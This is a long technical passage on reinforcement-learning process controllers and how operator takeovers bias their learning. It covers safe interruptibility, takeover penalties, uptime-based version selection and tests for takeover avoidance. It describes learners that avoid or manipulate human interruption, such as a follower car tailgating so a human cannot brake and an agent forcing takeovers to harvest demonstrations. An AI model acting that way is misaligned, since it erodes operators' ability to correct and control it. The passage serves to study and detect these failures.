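This is below 100, so the controller switches to cautious shifts. If it still tries an aggressive shift once in every 50, and the plant runs two shifts a day, the next attempt comes about 25 days later. If operators don't take over during that attempt, the estimate rises to 101.4 and the controller goes back to aggressive shifts. If they do, the estimate falls to 95.4, and it takes two attempts without a takeover to bring it back above 100, which means at least 50 more days. If the plant allows no exploration, the estimate stays at 99.2 indefinitely.

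If the controller overestimates a state's value, it keeps choosing that state and the results correct the estimate, but if it underestimates the value, it avoids the state and stops collecting the data that would correct the error. By contrast, a controller that relies on takeovers keeps entering the states where they occur, so takeovers become more frequent and an engineer has a chance to notice.

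Q-learning on executed actions loses data when operators take over, although a takeover doesn't lower its estimate for holding. It learns about holding only from shifts in which operators let the controller hold. If one shift in 50 is exploratory and operators take over in 40 percent of those, such a shift comes about once in 83. If the estimate for holding starts at 90, the learner needs at least four such shifts to raise it above 100, which takes more than five months.

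A field trial without operators shows how normal operation can leave a wrong estimate in place. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learning controller on the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana for a month. It used about 22 percent less energy than the existing controller. It refitted its thermal model of the house every night, and its estimate of solar gain became negative, which would mean that sunshine cooled the rooms. The researchers attributed this partly to not deliberately varying how they ran the heating, and partly to differences between the controller's chosen actions and what the thermostat did.

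### A manual switch that sometimes fails

The proof by Orseau and Armstrong avoids this trap by having the learner sometimes ignore a takeover. In one of its two schedules, the probability of honouring a takeover on the $n$-th visit to a state is

$$\theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $c'$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c' = 1$, the learner honours 90 percent of takeovers after 100 visits and 99 percent after 10,000. If operators tried to take over on every visit, the switch would fail them about 19 times in the first 100 visits and about 200 times in the first 10,000.

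The other schedule, $1 - c'/\log t$, depends on the total number of steps. With $c' = 1$ and five-minute steps, it reaches 90 percent after 76 days but would take far longer than the age of the universe to reach 99 percent.

A smaller $c'$ makes the switch more reliable but reduces exploration. With $c' = 0.01$, at least 99 percent of takeovers take effect under the first schedule, starting from the first visit. But random exploration also declines, as $c/\sqrt{n}$, so with two actions the chance of trying the less favoured one despite a takeover is $cc'/2n$. Over 10,000 visits, this adds up to about five tries if both constants are 1, and 0.05 tries if $c'$ is reduced to 0.01. The proof still holds because the total grows without limit, but it grows too slowly for any plant to benefit.

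El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that such slow schedules guard against the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step. They suggest that faster schedules may be enough in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether a faster schedule can keep the guarantee.

Operators cannot accept a manual switch that fails even one time in a hundred, so in a plant $\theta$ has to be 1 from the first day. The learner can still explore in states where operators sometimes leave it alone, because their inconsistency supplies the randomness, although they may leave it alone mainly when they know it is safe. Exploration stops in states where operators always take over, which are the states where an engineer most needs to know whether the takeovers were necessary.

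### Exploring in a simulator

No operator can overrule the learner in a simulator, so it can try actions there that nobody would allow on the plant. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) describes this approach for 14 gates between the sea and a fjord on the Danish west coast. The learner trains in a digital twin, a simulation of the water levels, with a horizon of three days, and starts learning a new strategy whenever a new forecast arrives. The paper rules out training on the real gates because the learner would discover bad operations by carrying them out. If nobody takes over in a digital twin, takeovers don't influence the values learned there.

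A digital twin's predictions contain the twin's errors. Suppose a column simulator predicts that holding course yields 110, when in fact the column would flood and yield 20. In most states, plant data would eventually expose such an error. But in states where operators always take over before the flooding starts, the error can persist through years of online learning. An engineer has to check the simulator in those states against physics or old incidents.

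Some plants have no simulator, so engineers have to build a substitute from logs. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, built models of a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, which logs 480 sensor channels every second. Their best models find the recorded moments most similar to the current one and replay what came next. The simulated membrane pressure resembled the real signal over 30,000 steps, while neural networks tended to collapse after 50 to 100. They built the models to choose learning rates for a learner that predicts sensor values but does not control the plant.

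This method replays only recorded transitions, which keeps it realistic but limits its ability to explore takeover-prone states. If operators backed down every time the plant reached such a state, the method has no example of holding there to replay.

Training in simulation also postpones the problem if the controller later learns online. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains PPO on a mechanistic model of a stirred-tank reactor, then proposes fine-tuning it on real process data to correct for the model's errors. Each record in that data holds measurements, an action and a reward, with no field for who chose the action. If operators intervened during fine-tuning, their takeovers would affect the controller's estimates.

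### What each online method assumes during a takeover

Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, together with a value estimate, the critic. They can be on-policy or off-policy. A simpler alternative is to tune the controller directly by running the plant with one set of parameters, measuring the result and trying another. The table applies if the record stores executed actions.

| Online method | Examples | Next action assumed during a takeover | Expected response |
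|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy actor-critic | A2C, PPO | The operator's, through the rewards and states that followed | Avoids takeovers or relies on them |
| Off-policy actor-critic | DDPG, SAC | The one the current policy would choose | Ignores them |
| Direct tuning | Bayesian optimisation, evolution strategies | None, since it scores whole trials | Avoids takeovers or relies on them |

The last column follows from the update rules, and there appears to be no plant test of it. An off-policy critic moves its estimate towards

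$$r + \gamma\, Q\bigl(x', \pi(x')\bigr)$$

where $\pi(x')$ is the policy's own choice in the next state. This is essentially the Safe Sarsa update. If operators always take over in $x'$, however, the critic has never seen the result of $\pi(x')$ and has to extrapolate.

Off-policy methods can also reuse old data, which slows the loss of information about avoided states. A memory of 100,000 five-minute steps covers almost a year. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network may overfit the states that interruptions push the system into. They suggest drawing more often on experiences from long after the last interruption, but did not test this.

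On-policy methods need fresh data after every policy update. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe how the code-completion tool Cursor Tab collects it every one and a half to two hours, from more than 400 million requests a day. A column with five-minute steps produces only 24 records in two hours, so an on-policy learner on a column must learn from very few takeovers at a time or wait weeks between updates.

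Direct tuning is also affected by chance. With takeovers in 40 percent of shifts, an aggressive setting averages 98 and a cautious one averages 100. Over a one-week trial (14 shifts), chance variation in the number of takeovers gives the average a standard deviation of about 4. The aggressive setting would therefore look better than the cautious one in a week with unusually few takeovers, and much worse than it is in a week with unusually many.

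Mulayim and colleagues' controller belongs to none of these families. It plans with its thermal model and adjusts its priorities using the rewards it predicts for its own plans, in which nobody intervenes. A takeover would distort the thermal model, because the nightly fit assumes the house received the action the controller planned, but it would not directly lower the value of a state.

### Freezing learning in manual

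Control engineers faced a version of this problem long before reinforcement learning. A self-tuning controller estimates a simple model of the process while it runs and uses that model to recalculate its own settings. Engineers usually freeze this adaptation while the loop is in manual and resume it after the operator hands control back.

One reason is that such estimators gradually forget old data. If an operator holds a valve still, new readings contain no information about the valve's effect, but the forgetting continues. In recursive least squares, a common method, a forgetting factor of 0.99 per five-minute step makes the estimator's measure of uncertainty grow by a factor of $1/0.99^{288} \approx 18$ in a day. The first disturbance after the operator hands back control can then push the settings far from their correct values.

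For a learned controller, freezing means leaving manual steps out of the updates. If the learner still estimates a value for the state in which the takeover began, the rewards earned under the operator no longer lower that state's estimated value. Freezing does not correct the bias caused by deleting bad outcomes, and it removes the feedback from visits that may have worried operators most.

It may also discard useful data. When an operator moves a valve, the data show how the plant responds to a move the controller might never have tried. If the record stores executed actions, an engineer can keep updating a process model during manual operation and freeze only the values and the policy.

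Freezing depends on detecting takeovers reliably. In the Indiana house, failures of outside software or measurement systems interrupted the learning controller five times, for about seven days in total. Mulayim and colleagues warn that when a command fails to reach the thermostat, the record pairs an action with a result it did not cause, which can corrupt learning. They recommend reading the setpoint back before using the data. In a plant, the same check would catch an operator who types a new setpoint without changing the mode.

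Little is public about how current deployments handle manual periods. RLCore's RLTune, launched on 22 June 2026, adjusts processes such as chemical dosing, pumping and aeration at water and wastewater plants, and keeps learning while it runs them. Operators can override it at any time. RLTune first learns from a year or two of historical data, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. RLCore's chief technology officer, Martha White, who also co-wrote the Drayton Valley study, told the magazine that the software learns from operators' decisions during takeovers only indirectly, through the historical data.

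White's description would fit a learner that stops learning while the plant is in manual. It leaves open whether rewards after a takeover affect the value of the state before it, and how the initial training treats old takeovers. RLCore's chief executive, Ganesh Rao, also gave a football game that will raise the load as an example of information only the operator has. If operators take over before big games, the log will contain takeovers whose cause no sensor recorded.

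The account of the house trial is similarly incomplete. Mulayim and colleagues excluded days with less than 20 hours of operation from their performance analysis, which left 23 days, but do not discuss what the learner did if occupants changed the thermostat themselves. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a controller whose plant model receives regular updates, and reports a drop in manual control from 20 days to less than one. It does not state the period these figures cover or how manual data were treated. Either better control or avoidance of operator takeover could explain such a drop, and a company that selected controller versions by this figure could not tell which was responsible.

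### Retraining on the last controller's log

Behdin and colleagues note that most deployed learners stop learning when they enter service and resume only when someone retrains them. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes practice as a repeated cycle of deployment, offline learning and redeployment. For takeovers, this cycle creates the same feedback loop as online training, but more slowly, because each controller's behaviour determines what data its successor learns from.

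The invented column log from earlier recorded 40 takeovers in 200 automatic hours at high pressure. Suppose a controller trained on it avoids high pressure, spending only 20 hours there the next year, with 4 takeovers. Technicians then replace the faulty analyser that had made operators nervous, and the true takeover rate falls from 0.20 to 0.01 per hour. By then the controller spends only 2 hours a year at high pressure, and 2 hours without a takeover are compatible with any rate up to about 1.5 per hour.

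Retraining on the latest year gives the learner almost no data on high pressure, so a pessimistic method will avoid it. Retraining on all three years gives the learner a takeover rate of 0.20 per hour (44 in 222 hours), as if the old analyser were still in place. In both cases, the controller can keep avoiding high pressure after the reason for doing so is gone.

The log's records of how the column responds to a given action remain useful until someone changes the column, but takeover rates go out of date whenever the instruments, the crew or the controller changes. It may help to fit a process model to executed actions from all three years and estimate takeover rates only from the period since the last such change. This would leave the takeover rate at high pressure unknown.

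Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed learner should never stop learning if it still receives a reward signal, partly because its own actions keep changing its environment. The argument is good where equipment wears or demand shifts. It is weaker for takeover avoidance, because a learner that never returns to high pressure gets no new data about it, however long training continues.

### Operators who change their habits

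Takeover rates also change as operators come to trust or distrust a controller. If operators take over in a fraction $f$ of aggressive shifts, an on-policy learner estimates the value of an aggressive start as $110 - 30f$ and chooses a cautious start when $f$ is above one third.

Suppose the controller learned caution when $f$ was 40 percent. After a smooth year, operators trust it more and would now step in only 20 percent of the time, so an aggressive shift would be worth 104. The controller cannot observe this because it no longer runs aggressive shifts. A controller that still runs them would detect a loss of trust immediately. An on-policy learner therefore reacts faster to losing operators' trust than to gaining it.

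Operators' trust may also rest on a narrow sample, because a controller that has avoided difficult states for a year has given them little chance to see how it handles those states. RLCore lets operators extend RLTune's autonomy as their trust grows, which is sensible if the trust comes from varied conditions. Otherwise, a controller with wider limits could enter states where neither it nor the operators have much experience.

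Operators' changing habits also make it harder to choose a learning rate. The convergence proofs require the rate to shrink. If it shrinks as $1/n$, the thousandth visit moves the estimate by only 0.1 percent of the difference, too little to adapt to a new crew. A constant rate lets the estimate adapt, but a single takeover may then reverse the controller's choice, as in the first example.

### Several learned controllers on one plant

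When several controllers learn on the same plant, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Orseau and Armstrong's definition, which compares a learner with the best possible policy, no longer works well. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with dynamic safe interruptibility, which has two conditions. The controllers must keep trying every action in every state even as $\theta$ approaches 1, and the probability of interruption must not affect what a given experience teaches:

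$$P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, x_t, u_t, \theta) = P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, x_t, u_t)$$

Here $Q_t$ denotes all the controllers' current estimates. Q-learners that learn the value of the joint action meet the second condition, but those that each see only their own actions do not, as described earlier.

This definition is weaker than the original. Interruptions may still make some experiences more common, and El Mhamdi and colleagues note that this can lead the learners towards one of several stable arrangements. For example, controllers for feed and reflux might settle on low feed with low reflux when high feed with high reflux would earn more.

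Exploration is also harder to guarantee. With $m$ learners, the schedule becomes $1 - c'/\sqrt[m]{n}$. For four controllers and $c' = 1$, the switch would work 90 percent of the time after 10,000 visits and 99 percent after 100 million.

Several learners together can also avoid takeovers in a way that a single learner cannot. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. Bob's car, behind him, learns to follow so closely that Adam is afraid to brake. In a plant, the controller of an upstream unit might learn to keep the buffer tank that feeds a column nearly full. Operators could still switch the column to manual, but cutting its feed would make the tank overflow.

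El Mhamdi and colleagues' remedy is pruning, which leaves out every step in which any controller is interrupted. This can discard a lot of data. If each controller is in manual 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, pruning leaves 59 percent of the steps with five controllers and 12 percent with twenty. One loop left permanently in manual would stop all learning unless the engineer excluded it from the interruption signal.

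Pruning avoids the deletion bias only if, given the state and action, an interruption does not depend on what happens next. This condition often fails in plants, and El Mhamdi and colleagues show in an appendix how pruning then goes wrong. If interruptions occur only when the system reaches a particular state, and pruning removes the steps that lead there, the learner underestimates how often its actions lead to that state or learns that they never do.

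Suppose pressure jumps in 20 percent of a column's five-minute steps. If operators decide before each step whether to take over, and do so half the time, pressure still jumps in 20 percent of the steps without a takeover. But operators watch the pressure during the step. If they take over in half of the steps in which it jumps, and in no others, it jumps in only 0.10 / 0.90 = 11 percent of the steps without a takeover, so the column looks safer than it is.

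Recording shorter steps can fix this error. With ten-second steps, the jump usually falls in one step and the takeover in a later one, so the jump stays in the data. Shorter steps do not help with the failing condenser fan, because pruning the hours when operators knew about it removes the evidence of how a failing fan affects the column.

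## Penalties for takeover and targets for uptime

In most of the examples so far, a controller learned to avoid takeovers because the column earned less while an operator was in charge. An engineer can also encourage avoidance directly, by subtracting a penalty from the reward at every takeover, or unintentionally, by judging controllers on how long they run without a takeover.

### How large a penalty changes the controller's choice

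Suppose a column earns 5 units an hour more at high pressure than at normal pressure, and operators take over at high pressure 0.2 times an hour. If the reward is production minus a penalty $c$ per takeover, running at high pressure costs an average of $0.2c$ an hour in penalties. The controller abandons high pressure once

$$0.2\,c > 5, \quad \text{that is, once } c > 25$$

The penalty has to exceed what the column gains in five hours at high pressure, the average time between takeovers at that pressure. The calculation treats takeovers as brief and assumes that none happen at normal pressure. If they happen at normal pressure 0.01 times an hour, as in the earlier invented log, the threshold rises slightly, to 26.3.

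Labour costs alone would seldom justify such a penalty. If a unit is worth €20, the threshold is €500 per takeover, far more than half an hour of an operator's time costs. A penalty equal to the labour cost would therefore leave the column at high pressure. An engineer who keeps raising the penalty until takeovers become rare will eventually pass the threshold, and the plant will then lose more in production than it saves in labour.

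The threshold also depends on what the controller can measure. In the example of the failing condenser fan, operators took over 0.70 times an hour at high pressure while the fan was failing and 0.03 times an hour otherwise, which gives thresholds of about 7 and 167. With a penalty of 50, a controller that measures the fan's condition leaves high pressure only while the fan is failing. A controller that measures only pressure can respond only to the overall rate of 0.20 takeovers an hour, so the same penalty makes it leave high pressure permanently.

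A penalty can also create avoidance in learners that otherwise ignore takeovers. In the shift example, Q-learning on executed actions values an aggressive start at 110 and a cautious one at 100, even if operators take over in 40 percent of aggressive shifts. If the engineer assigns a penalty of $c$ to the controller's last move before the takeover, the value of an aggressive start falls to $110 - 0.4c$, and the controller chooses the cautious start once $c$ exceeds 25. If the record attaches the penalty to the operator's move instead, the penalty lowers the value of backing down, which was already below that of holding. The aggressive start keeps its value of 110, so the penalty has no effect.

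### Takeovers as a training signal

The main argument for penalizing takeovers is that they contain expert knowledge that production figures may miss. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLIF* that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their example is a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard, but one that loses reward for the intervention can learn to avoid the situation that led to it.

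The only reward their method gives the learner is −1 for the step before an intervention and 0 for every other step. On a real robot arm with a human supervisor, the method learned within 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, succeeding every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95 percent success.

In simulation, Luo, Dong and colleagues varied the expert's skill and the timing of the interventions. The table gives their results for the weakest experts, on a scale where a reference optimal expert scores about 100. The last column is for HG-DAgger, which imitates the expert's corrections.

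| Task | Expert's own score | Penalty, well-timed interventions | Penalty, random interventions | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robotic hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The well-timed experts intervened about 95 percent of the time when their own action scored higher than the learner's on a reference value estimate by more than a set margin, and rarely otherwise. This let the learner far outperform the expert who supervised it. When the timing was random, most of the advantage disappeared. Plant operators presumably fall between these extremes, since they intervene because of real upsets but also because of drifting analysers and habit.

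Researchers had already used similar signals on vehicles. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) rewarded a car for the distance it covered before the safety driver took control, and it learned to follow a lane in a handful of training episodes. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a pavement robot to predict which actions would lead its human monitor to disengage it, and to plan routes that avoided disengagements. It navigated better than the imitation and reinforcement learning methods they compared it with. Kendall's reward has a safeguard against inactivity, because a parked car covers no distance. A reward for hours in automatic lacks this safeguard, because a column can run at half its normal feed for a year without a takeover.

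A small penalty can also discourage reliance on takeovers. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) warn in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* that a driving agent may otherwise learn to abuse human help, for example by steering off the road near its edge to make the person take over and demonstrate. In the earlier flooding example, relying on operators also raised the controller's score. When the record stored proposals, holding course averaged 102.3, against 100 for a cautious shift, because operators rescued 98 percent of the shifts in which the controller held course. A penalty of 5 per takeover lowers that average to 97.4, below the average for a cautious shift.

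### What a flat penalty leaves out

A flat penalty reduces the controller's reward by the same amount whether an operator takes over to prevent flooding or because of a faulty analyser. Penalising the first kind of takeover teaches the controller to avoid a hazard, but penalising the second teaches it to give up production for no physical reason. The controller also loses reward whenever an operator disagrees with it, so it is penalised for being corrected.

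A penalty also counts some losses twice if the learner's values include the operator's time in charge. In the high-feed example from the beginning, the column earned 4 units per step under the operator instead of 10. A two-hour takeover therefore reduces the total reward by 144 units before the engineer adds any penalty.

Human reaction time causes another error. Li, Peng and Zhou point out that people usually intervene a little after the faulty action, when the agent may already be correcting itself. Suppose a controller opens a steam valve too far at 10:00 and begins to close it at 10:05, just as the operator takes over. A flat penalty on the latest move teaches the controller not to close the valve. They instead make the penalty smaller the more closely the agent's action matches the direction of the person's, and apply it only at the first step of the intervention. In this example the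 penalty would be small, because the operator was also closing the valve.

### The lander that stayed off the ground

The clearest evidence on penalties is a proof in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) that avoiding interventions restricts what a learner may do but generally does not determine how well it does its task.

Let $d(x,u)$ be the share of time that a policy spends taking action $u$ in state $x$, with later steps counting for less, and let $\phi(x,u)$ be the probability that the supervisor intervenes there. The average intervention rate is

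$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{x,u} d(x,u)\,\phi(x,u)$$

The values of $d$ that policies can achieve form a convex shape with flat sides. Because $\mathcal{I}$ is linear in $d$, the policies with the lowest intervention rate make up one face of that shape. This face is a single corner, containing only the best policy, if the supervisor objects to every departure from the best action, but it can be a large flat side with many policies, including useless ones, if the supervisor objects only to one bad action in one state. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face.

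Suppose that on the invented column, low feed earns 5 units per step, moderate feed 8 and high feed 10, and operators take over only at high feed. Every mixture of low and moderate feed avoids takeovers, so a learner rewarded only for avoiding them gains nothing by choosing moderate feed over low. If the takeovers at high feed were unnecessary, the best policy is to always use high feed, and the best policy that avoids takeovers, constant moderate feed, earns 2 units less per step.

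To test the theory, the researchers trained controllers for a simulated lunar lander. The supervisor was usually an optimal policy trained beforehand on the true reward, and it could only trigger an emergency stop, not demonstrate a better action. Each controller started as an imperfect imitation of the optimal policy. After training, the researchers switched the supervisor off and evaluated each controller.

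In one experiment, a simple rule stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The lander was trained with RLIF, and its only reward was −1 for each intervention. It learned to stay away from the ground, so it avoided the stops but did not land. In another simulation, a running robot trained the same way bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

Pronovost and colleagues propose a correction called residual intervention fine-tuning, or RIFT, which also penalises departures from the policy the learner started with, $\pi_0$. It maximises

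$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Bigl(-\phi(x_t,u_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\pi(x_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(x_t)\bigr]\Bigr)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the old one's, and $\omega$ sets how much that matters. With a small $\omega$, the learner still avoids interventions, but among the ways of avoiding them it prefers one that resembles its earlier behaviour. The RIFT-trained lander landed.

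The table shows each lander's success rate when the supervisor stopped it for actions worse than the best one by more than a set margin. The researchers then made the supervisor less reliable.

| Supervisor's behaviour | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops promptly | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
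| Adds needless stops to about 80% of flights | 47% | 92% |
| Adds needless stops to about 99% of flights | 59% | 61% |

Most of the RLIF figures are uncertain by 15 to 25 percentage points either way, so the small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between the two methods is large in every row except the last. The needless stops in this test occurred at random. At a plant they may cluster around one bad analyser, which would teach the controller to avoid a particular state.

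RIFT depends on a starting policy with useful information about the task. When the researchers started from a policy trained only on interventions, which had a success rate of nearly 50 percent, RIFT made no meaningful improvement. At a plant, the starting policy could be a clone of experienced operators or the existing controller. If operators kept taking over during harmless high-pressure operation, RIFT would still avoid it, because RIFT only chooses among ways of avoiding takeovers.

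The lander result applies to process controllers only by inference. It comes from a simulation with simulated supervisors, and the RLIF learner received no reward for landing, whereas most process controllers are rewarded for production. With a very large takeover penalty, such a controller would probably choose the most productive operating point at which operators don't take over, which is moderate feed in the column example. Its reward would not favor low feed over moderate feed, but it would still lose 2 units per step if the takeovers at high feed were unnecessary.

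Pronovost and colleagues also found that avoidance can appear without a penalty. They set the reward for interventions to zero but recorded each emergency stop as the end of an episode. The lander should have kept its original behaviour, but it learned to avoid the stops, and its success rate collapsed. This is the terminal-flag error covered in the discussion of offline training, which also describes their solution.

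### Learning from thermostat overrides

Outside heavy industry, the closest case is a building controller that learns when occupants override its temperature setting. BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* describes a field study, published in 2026, in an occupied academic building in Ottawa. BrainBox AI sells building controls, and its technology chief co-wrote the study.

The controller makes small changes to the setpoint and waits for a reaction. It uses a multi-armed bandit, a method that tries several options and gradually favours those with the best results. A setting counts as a success if it lowers energy use without an override, and as a failure if someone overrides it by changing the thermostat. BrainBox AI reports savings of up to 12.7 percent in a zone where people accepted slightly lower winter temperatures. In another zone, where occupants preferred more warmth,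 the controller kept the temperature higher.

Avoiding overrides makes more sense here than in a refinery, because the occupants' comfort is part of the goal and the people who override the controller are the ones who feel the cold. But a lack of overrides is only weak evidence of comfort. Nobody overrides the thermostat in an empty room, so a controller that ignored occupancy would count every cold setting there as a success.

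Overrides also give only a rough idea of what people want. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort*, Korkusuz trained one controller on a standard comfort model and another on a simulated occupant's thermostat changes. The comfort model predicts how people would rate the temperature on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). The first controller kept the predicted rating within 0.2 of neutral, and the second kept it within 0.6. One likely reason is that people tolerate mild discomfort before adjusting the thermostat, so a controller that learns from overrides can't distinguish between settings inside that range. If the reward also penalizes energy use, the controller will tend to settle at the edge of the range that uses the least energy.

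### Choosing versions by uptime

A plant can end up with a controller that avoids takeovers even if the training algorithm doesn't take them into account and the reward contains no penalty for them. Engineers usually train several versions of a controller, because results vary with random starting values and settings. If they keep the version that spends the most hours in automatic, they favour versions that happen to avoid states where operators tend to take over.

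Suppose two versions of the controller for the invented column differ only in how much of their automatic time they spend at high pressure. Operators take over 0.20 times an hour at high pressure and 0.01 times an hour at normal pressure, and each takeover lasts five hours. High pressure again earns 5 units an hour more than normal pressure. During takeovers, operators run the column as productively as it runs at normal pressure.

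| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic time spent at high pressure | 15% | 5% |
| Takeovers per 1,000 automatic hours | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| Share of all hours in automatic | 84% | 91% |
| Extra production per hour, averaged over all hours | 0.63 | 0.23 |

Version B has higher uptime, although version A produces more even after accounting for its time in manual control. The difference would usually be visible within a month, with about 23 takeovers for version A and 13 for version B. If the engineers train new versions from B and select by uptime again, the controller may spend even less time at high pressure with each release.

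This selection works like an evolution strategy, except that the engineers compare the controllers. The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible covers only learning within one training run, so it doesn't rule out takeover avoidance that arises from choosing between runs.

Uptime has other weaknesses as a target. A controller still counts as being in automatic when operators have clamped its limits. If managers reward a shift for high uptime, operators may also hesitate to take over when they should, which would raise uptime without any change in the controller.

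### The ENEOS column

The best-known trial of reinforcement learning in a chemical plant shows why companies count operator interventions. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, ENEOS Materials looked for a process that still needed frequent adjustment by operators. It chose a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible.

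ENEOS and Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator they had built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered by hand the ones they accepted. The controller then ran the column directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022, for 840 hours, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Operators working at their previous pace would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Since the aim was to relieve them of this work, the number of interventions was a natural measure of success.

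However, the old adjustments were routine manual control, not takeovers from an earlier controller. The drop from one every 15 minutes to none shows that the company automated the task, but not how the new controller affected the takeover rate in any particular state. If takeovers occurred independently, 840 hours without one would be compatible with a rate of up to about one every 280 hours under the conditions the column went through. A controller that held the level steady by avoiding difficult conditions could have produced the same record.

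Other results make better control the more likely explanation. Over the following year, the column used about 40 percent less steam than under manual control, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C and the feed changed daily, neither of which the controller could influence. The controller also learned in a simulator, which would have included no takeovers unless it reproduced the operators' habits. By 2026, the controller had been in routine service for more than four years. These figures come from ENEOS, and they are more informative than the 840 hours because they cover the column's steam use as well as who was controlling it.

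Selection could also enter during the six months of review, before a controller moves any valves. An operator who rejects a recommendation is doing something similar to taking over. If a company kept the version with the fewest rejections, it would favour controllers that make familiar proposals, whether or not these were the best.

Suppliers' claims about uptime usually come with less evidence. Imubit, which sells reinforcement learning controllers to process plants, says that operators keep a veto but find the controller's moves so consistent that "manual intervention quickly becomes rare". It gives no takeover counts, production figures or operating ranges. The claim may well be true, but intervention would also become rare if the controller had simply learned to keep the plant in conditions that operators don't object to.

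## Testing a trained controller for takeover avoidance

A controller that seldom runs a column at high pressure may be avoiding takeovers, avoiding flooding, or holding the pressure steady. An engineer can look for the reason in the controller's learned values in a day or two. Retraining the controller in a simulator, with and without takeovers or with takeovers at a different pressure, takes days or weeks of computing. A comparison on the live plant can take more than a year.

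In this section's invented example, operators take over when the column's pressure passes 2.0 bar, but the column floods only at 2.4 bar. Between 2.0 and 2.4 bar, it runs safely and is more profitable than below 2.0 bar.

### Inspecting the learned values

The easiest test is to compute the controller's value estimate for a series of states with rising pressure and see where the estimate drops. A drop near 2.0 bar suggests that the controller has learned about takeovers, while a drop near 2.4 bar suggests that it has learned about flooding.

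The engineer can work out roughly how large the drop should be. Suppose the column earns 10 units per five-minute step, or 4 while an operator is in charge, and a takeover lasts two hours (24 steps). With a discount factor of 0.99, an immediate takeover lowers the value by

$$6 \times \frac{1-0.99^{24}}{1-0.99} \approx 129$$

out of 1,000. The real curve will be smoother, because operators don't always step in at once and a column at 1.95 bar often drifts above 2.0.

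Changing the pressure alone can produce a state that the column never reaches, such as high pressure with temperatures typical of low pressure, and the network's output there is an extrapolation. Comparing pairs of logged states from either side of 2.0 bar, with similar feed and weather, is safer.

Luo and colleagues used a similar method in the cooling trials, although they were not looking for takeover avoidance. They changed one setting in a logged state, for example moving a chiller's temperature setpoint by 0.5°F, and compared the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected. They collected a few dozen such relationships from experts and historical data, and the average error across them became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. They also trained ten copies of the network from different random starting values. If a column controller were trained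 the same way and the value estimate dropped at 2.0 bar in all ten copies, the drop would be unlikely to be an accident of training.

A cleaner check uses inputs that predict takeovers but have no physical effect. If the night crew takes over more readily, the engineer can give the controller the same state twice, including the same outdoor temperature, with the clock set to 3 a.m. and then to 3 p.m. The column behaves identically at both times, so a lower value at night probably comes from the crew's habits.

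Value inspection doesn't work on clones or controllers tuned by evolution strategies, which have no value estimate, and suppliers may not give access to their product's estimate. In those cases, the engineer can only compare the actions the controller proposes on either side of the boundary. A drop in value at 2.0 bar also doesn't prove that the controller stays below it, because the alternatives may be worth even less. And if the operators chose 2.0 bar for a good reason the engineer doesn't know, the drop may be correct.

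### Training twins in a simulator

To find out whether takeovers cause the avoidance, an engineer can train two controllers in a simulator with the same plant and reward, one with simulated takeovers and one without. The formal basis for this comparison is Langlois and Everitt's analysis, in which a learning algorithm avoids modifications of its actions only if the policy it produces depends on the rule for modifying them. That rule is the only difference between the two training runs.

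The simulated operator can take over at the rates estimated from the plant's logs, and should then act as real operators do, for instance by cutting the feed for two hours. PC-gym, which Bloor and colleagues list among the ready-made process simulators for reinforcement learning, may be enough for a first trial.

After training, the engineer runs both twins through the same feed and weather with learning and takeovers switched off. If the twin trained without takeovers spends 30 percent of its time above 2.0 bar and the other spends 12 percent, training with takeovers has reduced the time there by 18 percentage points. The takeovers have to be off because an operator who brings the pressure down would reduce the time above 2.0 bar even if the twins were identical. Pronovost and colleagues evaluated their landers the same way, and ran them separately with the supervisor to count interventions.

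The twin trained with takeovers also gets less experience above 2.0 bar, so it may avoid those pressures because it has too little data on them. Training it for longer, until both twins have spent the same number of hours above 2.0 bar under automatic control, shows how much of the difference is due to missing data.

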